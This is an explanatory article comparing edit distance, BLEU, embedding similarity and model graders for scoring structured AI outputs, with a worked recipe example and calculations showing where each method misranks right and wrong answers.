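# Edit distance, BLEU and embedding similarity compared with model grading for structured AI outputs

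## Structured outputs and four ways to score them

Structured output is text that an AI model writes in a fixed form, so that each part has a defined role. In a table, for example, every value belongs to a row and a column. Computer programs, lists of laboratory steps, and records in JSON, a notation that puts each value under a named field, are also structured output. People ask language models for structured output when a later step depends on the form, such as when a database takes in the record, a computer runs the program, or a technician follows the steps. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, name everyday commercial uses such as reading invoices, filling in medical records and turning documents into database entries.

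An evaluator may have thousands of structured outputs to score. Evaluators usually start with a reference for each output, an answer they consider correct, and compare the two. The choice of comparison can change the result. In *Structuring the Unstructured*, Deng, Chan and colleagues (2025) scored five models on writing tables from text. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, came second on measures of word overlap and similarity of meaning, but two other language models prompted to act as graders both ranked it last for faithfulness to the source.

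### Why exact matching fails

The simplest method, exact matching, checks whether the output and the reference are identical. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) reviewed 23 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for systems that draw answers from tables, and found exact matching to be the most common method. It takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same pair. When an answer can be written only one way, such as the label "positive" or "negative", there is little reason to use anything else.

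Most answers can be written in more than one way. *PoTRE* (2026) lists correct answers that strict matching rejected, such as 7/5 where the reference had 1.4, and "Option I" where it had "I". In a less clear case, a model answered "Aspergillosis" where the reference had "Fungal infection". Aspergillosis is a fungal infection, so the answer is more specific than the reference, and somebody has to decide whether to count it as correct.

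*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) shows how much exact matching can distort a result. The benchmark asks each model 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, once without help and once with the relevant rule in the prompt. Models answer in named fields, and every field must match the answer key exactly. In an early version, 168 of 3,042 model-question pairs were marked wrong under both conditions, which looked like failures of reasoning. Epstein then read the questions that accounted for most of these pairs and found that models had often given the right answer in a different form, such as "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", or "2-6" with a slightly longer dash.

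Epstein turned nine of these questions into multiple choice and ran every model on them again. Pairs that were wrong under both conditions fell from 107 to 16. Part of that drop may have occurred because answers are easier to recognise in a list, but Epstein's data cannot show how much. A smaller change, normalising the text to remove differences in capitals, dashes, underscores and leading articles before the comparison, fixed only 25 of the 107. Most of the others differed by paraphrase.

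Normalising helps only with the differences that its author foresaw. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives an example from two sets of mathematics problems. On one set, the scoring program reads answers as numbers, so 64, 64.0 and 64.00 are the same. On the other, it tidies the typesetting code and then mostly compares strings, so several ways of typesetting ½ count as one answer, but 0.5 counts as a different one.

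A harmless variation is a difference that leaves the meaning unchanged, and a critical error is one that would mislead someone who used the output. Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, describe both in tables that software had extracted from PDF files. Writing alpha as a typesetting command instead of a symbol doesn't change the meaning, and neither does writing "N/A" instead of a dash. But a lost decimal point turns 1.12 into 112, and a lost minus sign turns −2.8 into 2.8. Automatic comparison is difficult because a harmless variation can change many characters while a critical error may change only one.

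Evaluators can write down which differences they will forgive, but their lists conflict:

- *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) ignores the order of rows unless the question calls for sorting, and treats 0.227 and 22.7% as equal.
- Singh and colleagues make order count. A correct value in the wrong position in a list earns nothing, because in a receipt or a meeting transcript the position is part of the answer.
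- *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) allows for differences of scale when it compares two numbers, so that x can match x/100 or 100x. That is sensible for percentages. Applied to Horn and Keuper's table, the same allowance would let 112 pass for 1.12.

So "harmless" is a decision about a particular task, and someone who knows the task has to make it.

The reference answer can also be wrong. One of Epstein's questions was how long preventive treatment should last after acute rheumatic fever. The answer key came from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had since shortened the minimum from ten years to five. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current figure and were marked wrong, while eight gave the outdated figure and were marked right. A reference may also be just one of several good answers. Gomm and colleagues used a language model to check the questions in their benchmarks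 for ambiguity. In all but two of the benchmarks, more than half the questions could be read in more than one way. Most of those benchmarks still score answers against a single reference.

### A running example

A short recipe, written in the style of a laboratory protocol, contains most of these difficulties.

| | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | `mix(flour, 250 g); rest(30 min); bake(220 C, 25 min)` | |
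| Output A | `mix(250 g, flour); rest(0.5 h); bake(220 C, 25 min)` | right |
| Output B | `mix(flour, 250 g); rest(30 min); bake(120 C, 25 min)` | wrong |
| Output C | `mix(flour, 250 g); bake(220 C, 25 min); rest(30 min)` | wrong |

Output A lists the quantity before the ingredient and gives the resting time in hours, but a cook who followed it would do exactly what the reference prescribes. Output B copies the reference except for one digit, which sets the oven a hundred degrees too cool. Output C has every step and value right but puts baking before resting. A good scoring method should rank A above both B and C.

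The example also shows why a single rule about order won't work, since the order inside the brackets of `mix` doesn't matter but the order of the steps is critical.

### Four positions

**Text comparison** scores an output by its similarity to a reference, since two texts that say the same thing tend to look alike. Edit distance counts the changes needed to turn the output into the reference. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts the short runs of words that the two share. Neither requires knowledge of the subject, such as baking or chemistry. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of automatic scores for generated text, concludes that such measures suit short, factual texts.

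**Compare embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word or a text so that similar meanings get similar numbers. A contextual embedding also depends on the surrounding words. "0.5 h" and "30 min" should ideally get similar embeddings even though they share almost no characters. However, Oliva and colleagues document that a sentence and its negation can also get similar embeddings.

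One way to score a structured output is to **parse it and compare the parts**. Parsing turns the raw text into parts, such as cells, fields or function calls, so that a program can compare each one with its counterpart in the reference. A person, a set of rules or another model can do the parsing. Once `bake(120 C, 25 min)` has become a temperature and a time, the program can compare 120 with 220 as numbers. The parts can still be hard to match, though. Singh and colleagues give an example of a record with three fields, in which the model writes "United States" where the reference has "American". The other two fields match, so the record scores two thirds. Their measure that gives partial credit for shared words also produces a score of two thirds, because the two expressions share no words.

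A **model grader** is a language model prompted to score an output, usually with the reference provided. The evaluator can explain in ordinary language which differences to ignore and which details must match. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), for instance, instructs its grader to ignore punctuation and spacing but require the same sign and units. Gomm and colleagues find that recent benchmarks increasingly use model graders for open-ended outputs.

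### How a score is itself tested

Each of these methods produces a score, and the standard way to test whether that score means anything is to compare it with people's opinions. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) maintains that automatic scores are meaningful only to the extent that they reflect human judgment.

The comparison is normally a correlation. Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman correlation (ρ) is the same calculation on ranks instead of raw values, so it measures only how closely the score's ordering of the outputs matches the raters'. A score that always rises with quality, but along a curve, has a perfect Spearman correlation and a lower Pearson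 one. *Claim Automation* therefore relies on rank correlations, which don't assume a straight line.

Horn and Keuper's study is a good model of the procedure. They collected 518 pairs of tables, each containing a reference and an extracted version, and three people rated every pair from 0 to 10 for how well the content had survived. The raters got a general criterion but no detailed marking scheme, so any agreement between their ratings and an automatic score would reflect their judgment of the tables rather than a shared set of instructions. The average of the three ratings became the target. Each rater's scores correlated with the average of the other two at between 0.84 and 0.93, so it would be unreasonable to expect an automatic score to reach a correlation of 1.

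Oliva and colleagues give several reasons why correlations from different studies are hard to compare. Researchers first tested BLEU on translation and ROUGE (a similar measure of word overlap) on summaries, and later studies used other tasks, raters and statistics. Correlations also tend to weaken when all the tested systems are good, which matters more as models improve.

A score may rank whole systems correctly and still be a poor guide to the quality of a single output. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of models that write code for simulated driving scenarios, found that a similarity score derived from edit distance agreed with the experts better than BLEU did over whole datasets. For individual files, the automatic scores had limited power to predict quality. The dataset result may be enough for choosing between two models, but it is not enough for deciding whether to run a particular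 protocol.

An execution test checks some outputs more directly by running them and examining what they do. Benchmarks for database queries often run the model's query and the reference query on the same data and compare the results, so the wording of the model's query doesn't matter. However, Gomm and colleagues point out that two queries with different meanings can return the same result by coincidence. The test also works only on outputs that a computer can run, such as programs, and not on outputs such as recipes.

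### Where the positions part

Scoring methods can differ widely in how well they agree with experts. Deng and colleagues had three people rate tables, graphs and charts that models had produced. Older measures of word overlap, embedding similarity and code similarity correlated with the ratings of faithfulness at only 0.10 to 0.28 (Pearson). A model grader's correlations with the human ratings were 0.73 to 0.77 across four criteria. However, the human check on the grader covered only 30 outputs per dataset, and the older measures did better on the coherence of tables than on faithfulness, with correlations above 0.5. Later sections cover how far this pattern holds for other kinds of output.

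A high correlation does not guarantee that a score is sensitive to critical errors. Across a few hundred outputs ranging from excellent to useless, a score can track overall quality well and still overlook a missing minus sign in an otherwise perfect table. Outputs B and C are the clearest tests of this sensitivity because nearly everything in them is right.

Comparing outputs part by part requires someone to write parsing rules, and an output that breaks the expected form may never be compared. Singh and colleagues give no credit for values when a response is not valid JSON. On their text questions, this rule had little effect on most models' scores, since 19 of 21 failed to produce valid JSON less than 2% of the time, but GPT-OSS 20B failed on 659 of 5,000. An evaluator can instead use a language model to do the parsing. One benchmark in Gomm and colleagues' review does this for data-analysis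 code, and they note that the step introduces its own errors.

Scores also depend on whether the grader can be trusted. Epstein kept models out of the scoring, arguing that evaluators rarely report how their graders fail. Gomm and colleagues cite one study in which model graders were highly accurate on simple descriptive questions, and another in which they agreed with human experts only 67% of the time on harder ones. Rule-based checkers can fail in stranger ways. *Fyan* (2026) examined a program that tries to prove two pieces of formal mathematics equivalent. The program accepted a reference file compared with itself, but could return "not proven" when the only change was a new name for one separately declared structure.

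## The case for comparing the text: edit distance and BLEU

Edit distance and BLEU are simple enough to work out by hand. Anyone with the output, the reference and the settings can recompute a score and trace it to particular characters or words. People who defend these scores see this as a main strength. It also makes the failures easy to diagnose, as the recipe shows.

### How edit distance works

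The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced the standard form of edit distance in 1965, in work on codes that correct errors in transmitted messages. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another.

Trying every possible series of changes would take far too long, so programs build the answer up from shorter pieces. Call the reference s and the output t, and let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i symbols of s and the first j symbols of t. If one piece is empty, the distance is just the length of the other, so d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from three values already known:

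```
d(i, j) = the smallest of
            d(i−1, j) + 1        delete the i-th symbol of s
            d(i, j−1) + 1        insert the j-th symbol of t
            d(i−1, j−1) + k      keep or substitute
```

Here k is 0 if the i-th symbol of s and the j-th symbol of t are the same, and 1 if they differ.

The resting time in the recipe makes a small example. The reference has "30 min" and output A has "0.5 h". The reference runs down the side of the table and the output along the top:

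| | (empty) | 0 | . | 5 | space | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| space | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| i | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| n | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The distance is the number in the bottom right corner, 5. Working back through the table shows one way to make these edits, which is to delete the 3, keep the 0 and replace the remaining four characters. The 0 matches only by coincidence, since it stands for different things in "30" and "0.5". So two identical durations are five edits apart, while the right and wrong oven temperatures, 220 and 120, are one edit apart.

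A table for the whole recipe has fewer than 3,000 cells, and a computer fills it almost instantly. Tree edit distance extends the same idea from sequences to trees, and it can compare two tables by representing each as a tree.

### The unit and the normaliser

Nothing in the definition requires the symbols to be characters. They can be words, whole steps or only the names of the steps, and the choice matters a great deal. These are the distances from the reference recipe to each output:

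| Unit | Units in the reference | A (right) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 52 | 15 | 1 | 24 |
| Word, without punctuation | 12 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Whole step | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Step name | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Of A's 15 character edits, 10 come from putting the quantity before the flour and 5 from the resting time. C is even further away because Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving a block of text and instead counts the edits needed to rewrite most of it in place. A therefore ranks ahead of C, as it should, but far behind B.

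When edit distance is measured in whole steps, any difference inside a step counts as a full substitution, so A's two reworded steps add as much to the distance as C's two misplaced ones.

Comparing step names handles order much better. A has the same names in the same sequence as the reference, so its distance is 0, and C's is 2. Some variants of edit distance count a swap of neighbouring symbols as a single change, which would reduce C's distance to 1. Edit distance over laboratory steps works on this principle. But B also scores 0, because the oven temperature isn't part of the step's name. Comparing names also requires extracting them from the text first, which takes a little parsing.

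Giving digit changes more weight, on the grounds that digits carry the quantities, doesn't help here, because B stays closer to the reference however large the weight. Read in order, the digits of the reference are 2503022025 and those of A are 2500522025, so turning one recipe into the other requires changing at least two digits. B requires only one such change.

Raw distances grow with the length of the text, so evaluators usually normalize them. Dividing by the length of the reference gives 15/52, or 0.29, for A and 1/52, or 0.02, for B. Many evaluators subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity, which is 0.71 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.54 for C.

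When edit distance is divided by a length, the choice of length can change the score as much as the text does. "30 min" and "0.5 h" are 5 edits apart. If the reference is "30 min", dividing by its length gives 0.83. If the reference is "0.5 h", the result is 1, the same score as two strings with nothing in common. Dividing by the combined length gives 0.45 in both cases. Dividing by the reference's length can also produce a score above 1. If the reference is "1.4" and the model writes "The answer is 1.4", the distance is 14 and the score is 14/3, or 4.7. Dividing by the length of the longer string gives 0.82, which is still a bad score for a correct answer.

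Normalising also makes a mistake look smaller in a longer output. On step names, C's distance of 2 becomes 2/3 when divided by the three steps in the reference. In a twenty-step protocol, the same swap of two neighbouring steps would score 2/20, or 0.1, although it could do as much damage to the experiment.

### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM created BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", because judging translations by hand was slow and expensive. They wanted a cheap substitute that researchers could run whenever they changed a system. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. They compared BLEU scores with people's judgments of translation quality and reported a high correlation. For judges who read only the language of the translation, the correlation was highest when BLEU matched runs of up to four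 words.

BLEU first splits the texts into tokens, which here are words and numbers. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "bake 220 C" is a 3-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the n-gram precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

BLEU clips its counts, which means it counts an n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference. Otherwise, an output could get a perfect p₁ by repeating one word from the reference. The reference recipe contains "min" twice, so an output consisting of "min" twelve times would have a clipped precision of 2/12.

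BLEU then combines the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. This favours outputs that do reasonably well on all four more than an ordinary average would.

Precision alone would reward very short outputs, since a single correct word has a precision of 1. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has c tokens and the reference has r, then:

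```
BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1               if c > r
BP = exp(1 − r/c)    if c ≤ r
```

Without punctuation, the reference recipe is "mix flour 250 g rest 30 min bake 220 C 25 min", which has 12 tokens. Each of the three outputs also has 12 tokens, so the brevity penalty is 1 for all three.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 10/12 | 5/11 | 3/10 | 2/9 | 0.40 |
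| B (wrong) | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 0.73 |
| C (wrong) | 12/12 | 9/11 | 6/10 | 3/9 | 0.64 |

Both wrong answers, B and C, score higher than A, the correct one. B has one token that is not in the reference, 120, which breaks one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. C has exactly the same words as the reference, and the only n-grams that fail to match are those that run from one step into the next. A matches fewer n-grams than either because its harmless differences are spread over the first half of the recipe, where they interrupt nearly every run of matching words.

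The position of an error also affects the BLEU score. If the only mistake were in the last token, so that the recipe ended "25 h" instead of "25 min", only one n-gram of each length would fail to match. The score would be 0.90, even though the baking time would be 60 times as long as it should be.

The brevity penalty can also be too mild. A recipe that stopped after the resting step would have 7 tokens, all of them correct, so its BLEU score would equal its brevity penalty, exp(1 − 12/7), or 0.49. It would still score higher than A, even though it leaves out the baking.

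BLEU can handle harmless variation by accepting several references. An n-gram then counts as correct if it occurs in any of them, up to the highest number of times it occurs in any single reference. If the evaluator adds A's wording as a second reference, A scores 1 while B's and C's scores don't change, which corrects the ranking. But somebody has to write the references, and even a three-step recipe has eight versions if flour and quantity can go in either order and each of the two times can be given in either of two units.

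### Whole collections, single outputs and smoothing

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole collection of translations at once. It divides the total number of matching n-grams across all the outputs by the total number of n-grams in them. The result can differ a good deal from the average of the individual scores.

Short outputs show why. Suppose the program splits the recipe only at spaces and leaves the punctuation attached, so that `min);` and `min)` are different tokens. C then shares no 4-gram with the reference, so its 4-gram precision is zero. Because the geometric mean multiplies the precisions, C's whole score is also zero. B still scores 0.60, so the average of the two scores is 0.30. If the program pools their n-grams before computing the score, the pair scores 0.45.

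Across thousands of sentences, zero counts are rare. For single outputs they are common, and programs deal with them by smoothing, which means replacing a zero with a small positive number. Exponential smoothing, a common method, treats the first zero count as a half, the next as a quarter, and so on. The effect on the recipe is large:

| Output | Punctuation dropped | Split at spaces | Split at spaces, smoothed |
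|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B (wrong) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C (wrong) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.33 |

C's BLEU score can be 0.64, 0.33 or 0, depending on how it is calculated. The score in the middle column reflects a change in punctuation, because moving the final step changed which closing bracket was followed by a semicolon. An evaluator who saw only that column might wrongly conclude that BLEU is good at catching steps in the wrong order.

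### Why the settings must be reported

Translation researchers found the same problem in their own results. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one translation system after preparing the text in several common ways. For German into English, the same translations scored between 31.2 and 33.0 points (papers usually multiply BLEU by 100), depending only on how the words were split. Across twelve language directions, the difference averaged about one point, which Post notes is larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

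Most of the trouble came from researchers splitting the reference themselves before running the scoring program, which changes the n-grams that the output has to match. Ignoring capital letters also raised one German-to-English score from 33.0 to 34.2, and researchers were often unclear about whether they had done so. Adding a second reference lifted one system's English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25.

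Post then tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used. The settings were unclear for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The problem had also affected Post's own research, where an early version of the workflow altered the reference and shifted scores by half a point.

The remedy was a program called sacreBLEU. It downloads the standard test sets, so that users never handle the references, and splits the text into tokens itself. It also prints a short line recording its version and settings, such as the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the smoothing method and the tokeniser, so that users can check that two scores were computed the same way before comparing them.

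Not all researchers adopted the remedy. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that authors were still comparing scores without knowing how the other paper had split its text. Some compared sacreBLEU scores with scores from other programs, and many left out sacreBLEU's line of settings. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2022) rescored earlier work in its area and found differences of up to 1.7 points. Altered references had inflated some of the earlier scores.

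The risk is greater for structured output because much of the text is punctuation. A tokeniser built for English sentences may not split brackets, underscores, decimal points or minus signs the way a table or a program needs. A BLEU score for JSON records means little unless the evaluator says how the scoring program split them into tokens. CodeBLEU, a variant for programs, is partly based on the same n-gram counts.

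### The defenders' case

Defenders of these methods have a reasonable case, despite scores like those for the recipe. Most of it concerns evaluations that score thousands of outputs repeatedly over several years.

Edit distance and BLEU always give the same score for the same texts and settings. If a score goes up after a change to the system, the evaluator knows that the outputs have changed and doesn't need to wonder whether the grading was inconsistent. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) criticizes how much researchers rely on BLEU, but accepts that it is a fast and repeatable way to measure overlap with a reference.

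Edit distance and BLEU take almost no compute. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU could score outputs up to 48 times faster than a reward model (a language model trained to predict which answers people will prefer) with 8 billion parameters. An evaluator can therefore score every output instead of a sample, and repeat this after every change. Writing the references takes the most effort, although many datasets already include them.

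A text score is also easy to audit. When two outputs get different BLEU scores, anyone can list the n-grams that made the difference. Chang and colleagues do this for a prompt that asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. One answer scored 0.18 and another 0.10, and the matching n-grams show that the better answer scored higher because it labelled both languages and gave the figure 6.1 billion. The recipe scores are bad, but an evaluator can inspect them in the same way and find out exactly what is wrong with them in a minute or two, which is seldom possible with a large model's judgment.

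BLEU also lets researchers compare results across time. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, points out that nearly every translation paper reported BLEU until recently, so the scores form a historical record of the field's progress. Post credits BLEU, together with larger human evaluations, with guiding a decade and a half of improvement. Many of the old scores used unknown settings, which weakens this argument. It holds for scores with recorded settings, or for old outputs that somebody has kept and can score again.

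Finally, neither method depends on a model. If a company changes or withdraws the model behind a grader, nobody can reproduce the grades. The formula for edit distance has not changed since 1965, so a laboratory that wants to compare this year's protocols with those of ten years from now will be able to run the same calculation.

These advantages make scores repeatable and mean they take little compute, but they don't show whether the scores track quality, which requires separate evidence. A repeatable score can be wrong every time, as it is for output A.

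### How well BLEU tracks quality

Some of the best recent evidence comes from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a contest for automatic scoring methods. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU and dozens of newer methods with human ratings. Professionals wrote reference translations from scratch for 14 language pairs.

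One of the two abilities they tested was deciding which of two translation systems is better overall. BLEU scored 0.770 on this, where 1 would be perfect agreement with the human raters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, grading without a reference translation, scored 0.849, and a grader built on OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.846 with a reference.

The other ability was ranking different translations of the same passage. BLEU scored 0.543 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.489. The grader built on o3 was barely ahead of BLEU, at 0.549. chrF, which works like BLEU but uses runs of characters, scored highest at 0.554.

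Lavie and colleagues call it surprising that the older scores did so well, and they don't have a firm explanation. They had deliberately chosen difficult texts, the passages were longer and fewer than in earlier years, and the languages were more varied. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is also uneven, because only BLEU had a professional translation to work from.

All the scores for single passages are also low. A control that the organisers computed from the translation alone, without the original text or the reference, reached 0.494. BLEU's lead over GPT-4.1 is about the same size as its lead over this control. That lead over GPT-4.1 is a good reason not to assume that a language model will beat a simple formula, but it doesn't make BLEU reliable for judging a single passage.

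Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on 889 general chatbot requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Other models wrote reference answers for each request. With five references, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one people preferred 74.2% of the time. The figure for a reward model with 27 billion parameters was 77.6% (the paper's introduction gives 75.6%).

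That is much better than BLEU's reputation would suggest. However, always picking the longer answer agreed with people 65.1% of the time, so BLEU beat this very crude rule by about nine percentage points.

Agreement also depended heavily on the references. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was above 72%. With one from a very small model, it fell to 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5%, probably because they were about four and a half times as long as the answers, so most of their n-grams had no match.

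BLEU was weakest on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because the same expression can be written in several equivalent ways, as with "30 min" and "0.5 h". This matters for structured output because much of its content is numbers, units and formulas.

*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) used BLEU to estimate when a translation is good enough to use in an emergency. People rated translations into English from Dinka, Tigrinya, Lingala and Hindi. BLEU correlated with their ratings at 0.94 (Pearson), and a score of about 23.5 corresponded to the lowest acceptable rating. But the correlation is based on only seven sets of translations, and the researchers picked the languages to cover a wide range of quality. That makes a high correlation easier to get, because large differences in quality are the easiest to detect with any score.

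The 2026 thesis on translation similarly describes BLEU as effective at spotting poor translations and large improvements, but less dependable when the translations are already good.

### Who still uses BLEU, and for what

Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, describes how BLEU became a standard. In 1990, none of the 25 papers at the main conference on text generation included a structured quantitative test. Ten years later, researchers were trying many different methods. By 2010, reviewers expected papers on translation to report BLEU and papers on summarisation to report ROUGE. Researchers in text generation kept using human raters, partly because of evidence that automatic scores were unreliable for their work.

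BLEU remains the usual choice in translation. Yang and colleagues analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025, using language models to extract the evaluation methods. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the papers on translation, and in 87.4% of those only on translation. It was also the most common automatic score in papers on dialogue, where a remark can have many good replies and there is little reason to expect a good one to match the reference.

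Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia". They attribute part of it to older datasets, which typically supply one reference per item and so make it natural to compare outputs with that reference. In a sample of 50 papers, most mentions of an automatic score included no explanation of what quality it was supposed to measure. They recommend treating BLEU as a secondary baseline for open-ended text and adding a score based on meaning.

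More recently, Chang and colleagues used BLEU as the reward in training, so that a model learned to write answers that shared more n-grams with the references. One of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 34.3 on four benchmarks before this training and 44.6 after it. It averaged 45.9 when a reward model replaced BLEU, and 40.0 after ordinary training on the reference answers. The training prompts were mostly writing tasks, where BLEU had agreed well with the reward models, so the result may not apply to tables or calculations.

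*TensorBLEU* (2025) provides a program that computes a BLEU score for each sentence on the GPUs already training the model. Speed matters more during training than in a final evaluation because the model receives an enormous number of scores. The program is not meant to replace sacreBLEU for published results.

Reiter thinks comparison with human-written references is losing its value for a more basic reason, which is that language models can now write as well as people do, and sometimes better. If the output may be better than the reference, a difference between them no longer indicates a fault. Reiter also argues that a medical system would be unacceptable if 0.1% of its outputs were harmful, even if the rest were good. Those harmful cases would barely lower an average BLEU score, particularly if they looked like output B.

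### Where comparing the text is enough

These objections mostly concern open-ended writing. Yang and colleagues left out tasks whose outputs can be checked by running them or by looking for one exact answer. For some structured outputs, the reference is the only acceptable text, so any difference from it is an error.

The case for edit distance is clearest in transcription. When a model copies serial numbers from photographs or transcribes a printed page, the correct output is an exact copy. The number of edits is therefore close to the number of mistakes, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives an error rate per character or per word. Levenshtein had a similar problem in mind, in which messages pick up errors in transmission.

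In Horn and Keuper's tables, the harmless change from a dash to "N/A" counts as three edits, while a lost decimal point counts as only one. An evaluator using edit distance on such tables therefore has to fix the notation first, either in the instructions to the model or by converting both texts to the same form.

The same treatment would help with the recipe. Suppose the instructions required the ingredient before the quantity and all times in minutes. A model giving the same answer as A would then have to match the reference word for word, so its edit distance would be 0. B would still be 1 edit away and C 24, so the correct answer would score best.

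But it would win by only one edit. B's similarity is 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any pass mark below that would let it through. To catch B, the evaluator has to require a distance of zero, which is just exact matching. Edit distance is still useful for outputs that fail, because it roughly indicates how much typing it would take to correct them. B needs only one keystroke, but someone first has to notice that the oven temperature is wrong.

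## The case for comparing contextual embeddings

Edit distance and BLEU give an output a low score when its wording differs from the reference. Supporters of embedding scores prefer to compare the texts' meanings. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second has the same meaning as the reference.

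### From text to vectors

An encoder is a language model that turns text into embeddings, also called vectors. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a well-known example. It splits the text into tokens, breaking unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. It then looks up a starting vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. The vectors pass through layers, often 12 or 24, and each layer adjusts every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens around it. As a result, "rest" has one vector in "rest the dough for 30 min" and a different one in "add the rest of the flour".

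BERT learned to predict hidden words in a large collection of text. Words that fit the same contexts tend to get similar vectors, which helps with synonyms such as "foreign" and "imported". But "120" and "220" also fit many of the same contexts, as do "Monday" and "Tuesday".

### How BERTScore works

BERTScore compares every token in the reference with every token in the output. It measures the similarity of two vectors x and y by the cosine of the angle between them:

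```
cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)
```

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the reference is "rest 30 min" and the output is "rest half an hour". The similarities in this table are invented:

| Reference ↓ / Output → | rest | half | an | hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rest | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
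| 30 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| min | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

BERTScore uses greedy matching, which pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token already has a partner. Recall is the average of the best matches for the reference's tokens, so it uses the highest number in each row. Precision does the same for the output's tokens and uses the highest number in each column. F1 combines the two:

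```
recall    = (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.80) / 3        = 0.82
precision = (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.74
F1        = 2 × 0.82 × 0.74 / (0.82 + 0.74) = 0.78
```

Leaving something out of the output tends to lower recall, and adding something tends to lower precision. Here precision is lower because "an" has no good match in the reference.

Evaluators can also give rare tokens more weight by weighting each token by −log of the share of reference texts that contain it. If half of all reference recipes contain "bake" and one in fifty contains "220", the weights are 0.69 and 3.91, so "220" counts more than five times as much. Zhang and colleagues found that these weights helped with image captions but made little consistent difference for translation.

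Raw scores are hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences can score well above 0. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used the average score of a million random sentence pairs as a baseline, b, for each language and encoder. The rescaled score is (score − b) / (1 − b). For one English-to-German translation system, this turned 0.867 into 0.656. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the outputs.

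### One vector for the whole text

A simpler method turns each text into a single vector and compares the vectors by cosine similarity. Each vector can be the average of the text's token vectors or the output of an encoder trained to produce one vector per text. Some papers call this a variant of BERTScore, which is confusing because it involves no token matching, precision or recall. An evaluator also can't see which word lowered the score.

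In *SEMSCORE*, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) proposed this method for grading chatbot answers. They used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, which its developers had trained on a billion pairs of sentences.

### Why evaluators use embeddings

The main advantage of comparing contextual embeddings is that a reworded answer can still score well. In one of Aynetdinov and Akbik's examples, the reference was "Glad you made it safe and sound" and the model wrote "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues." A human rater gave the answer the top grade, but its BLEU score was 6.57 out of 100.

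Embedding scores also need no task-specific rules. The same program can compare two recipes, two repair orders or two JSON records, and it still returns a score when the JSON is invalid.

Comparing contextual embeddings is also fast. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translations in 15.6 seconds on a single graphics card of the time, compared with 5.4 seconds for sacreBLEU.

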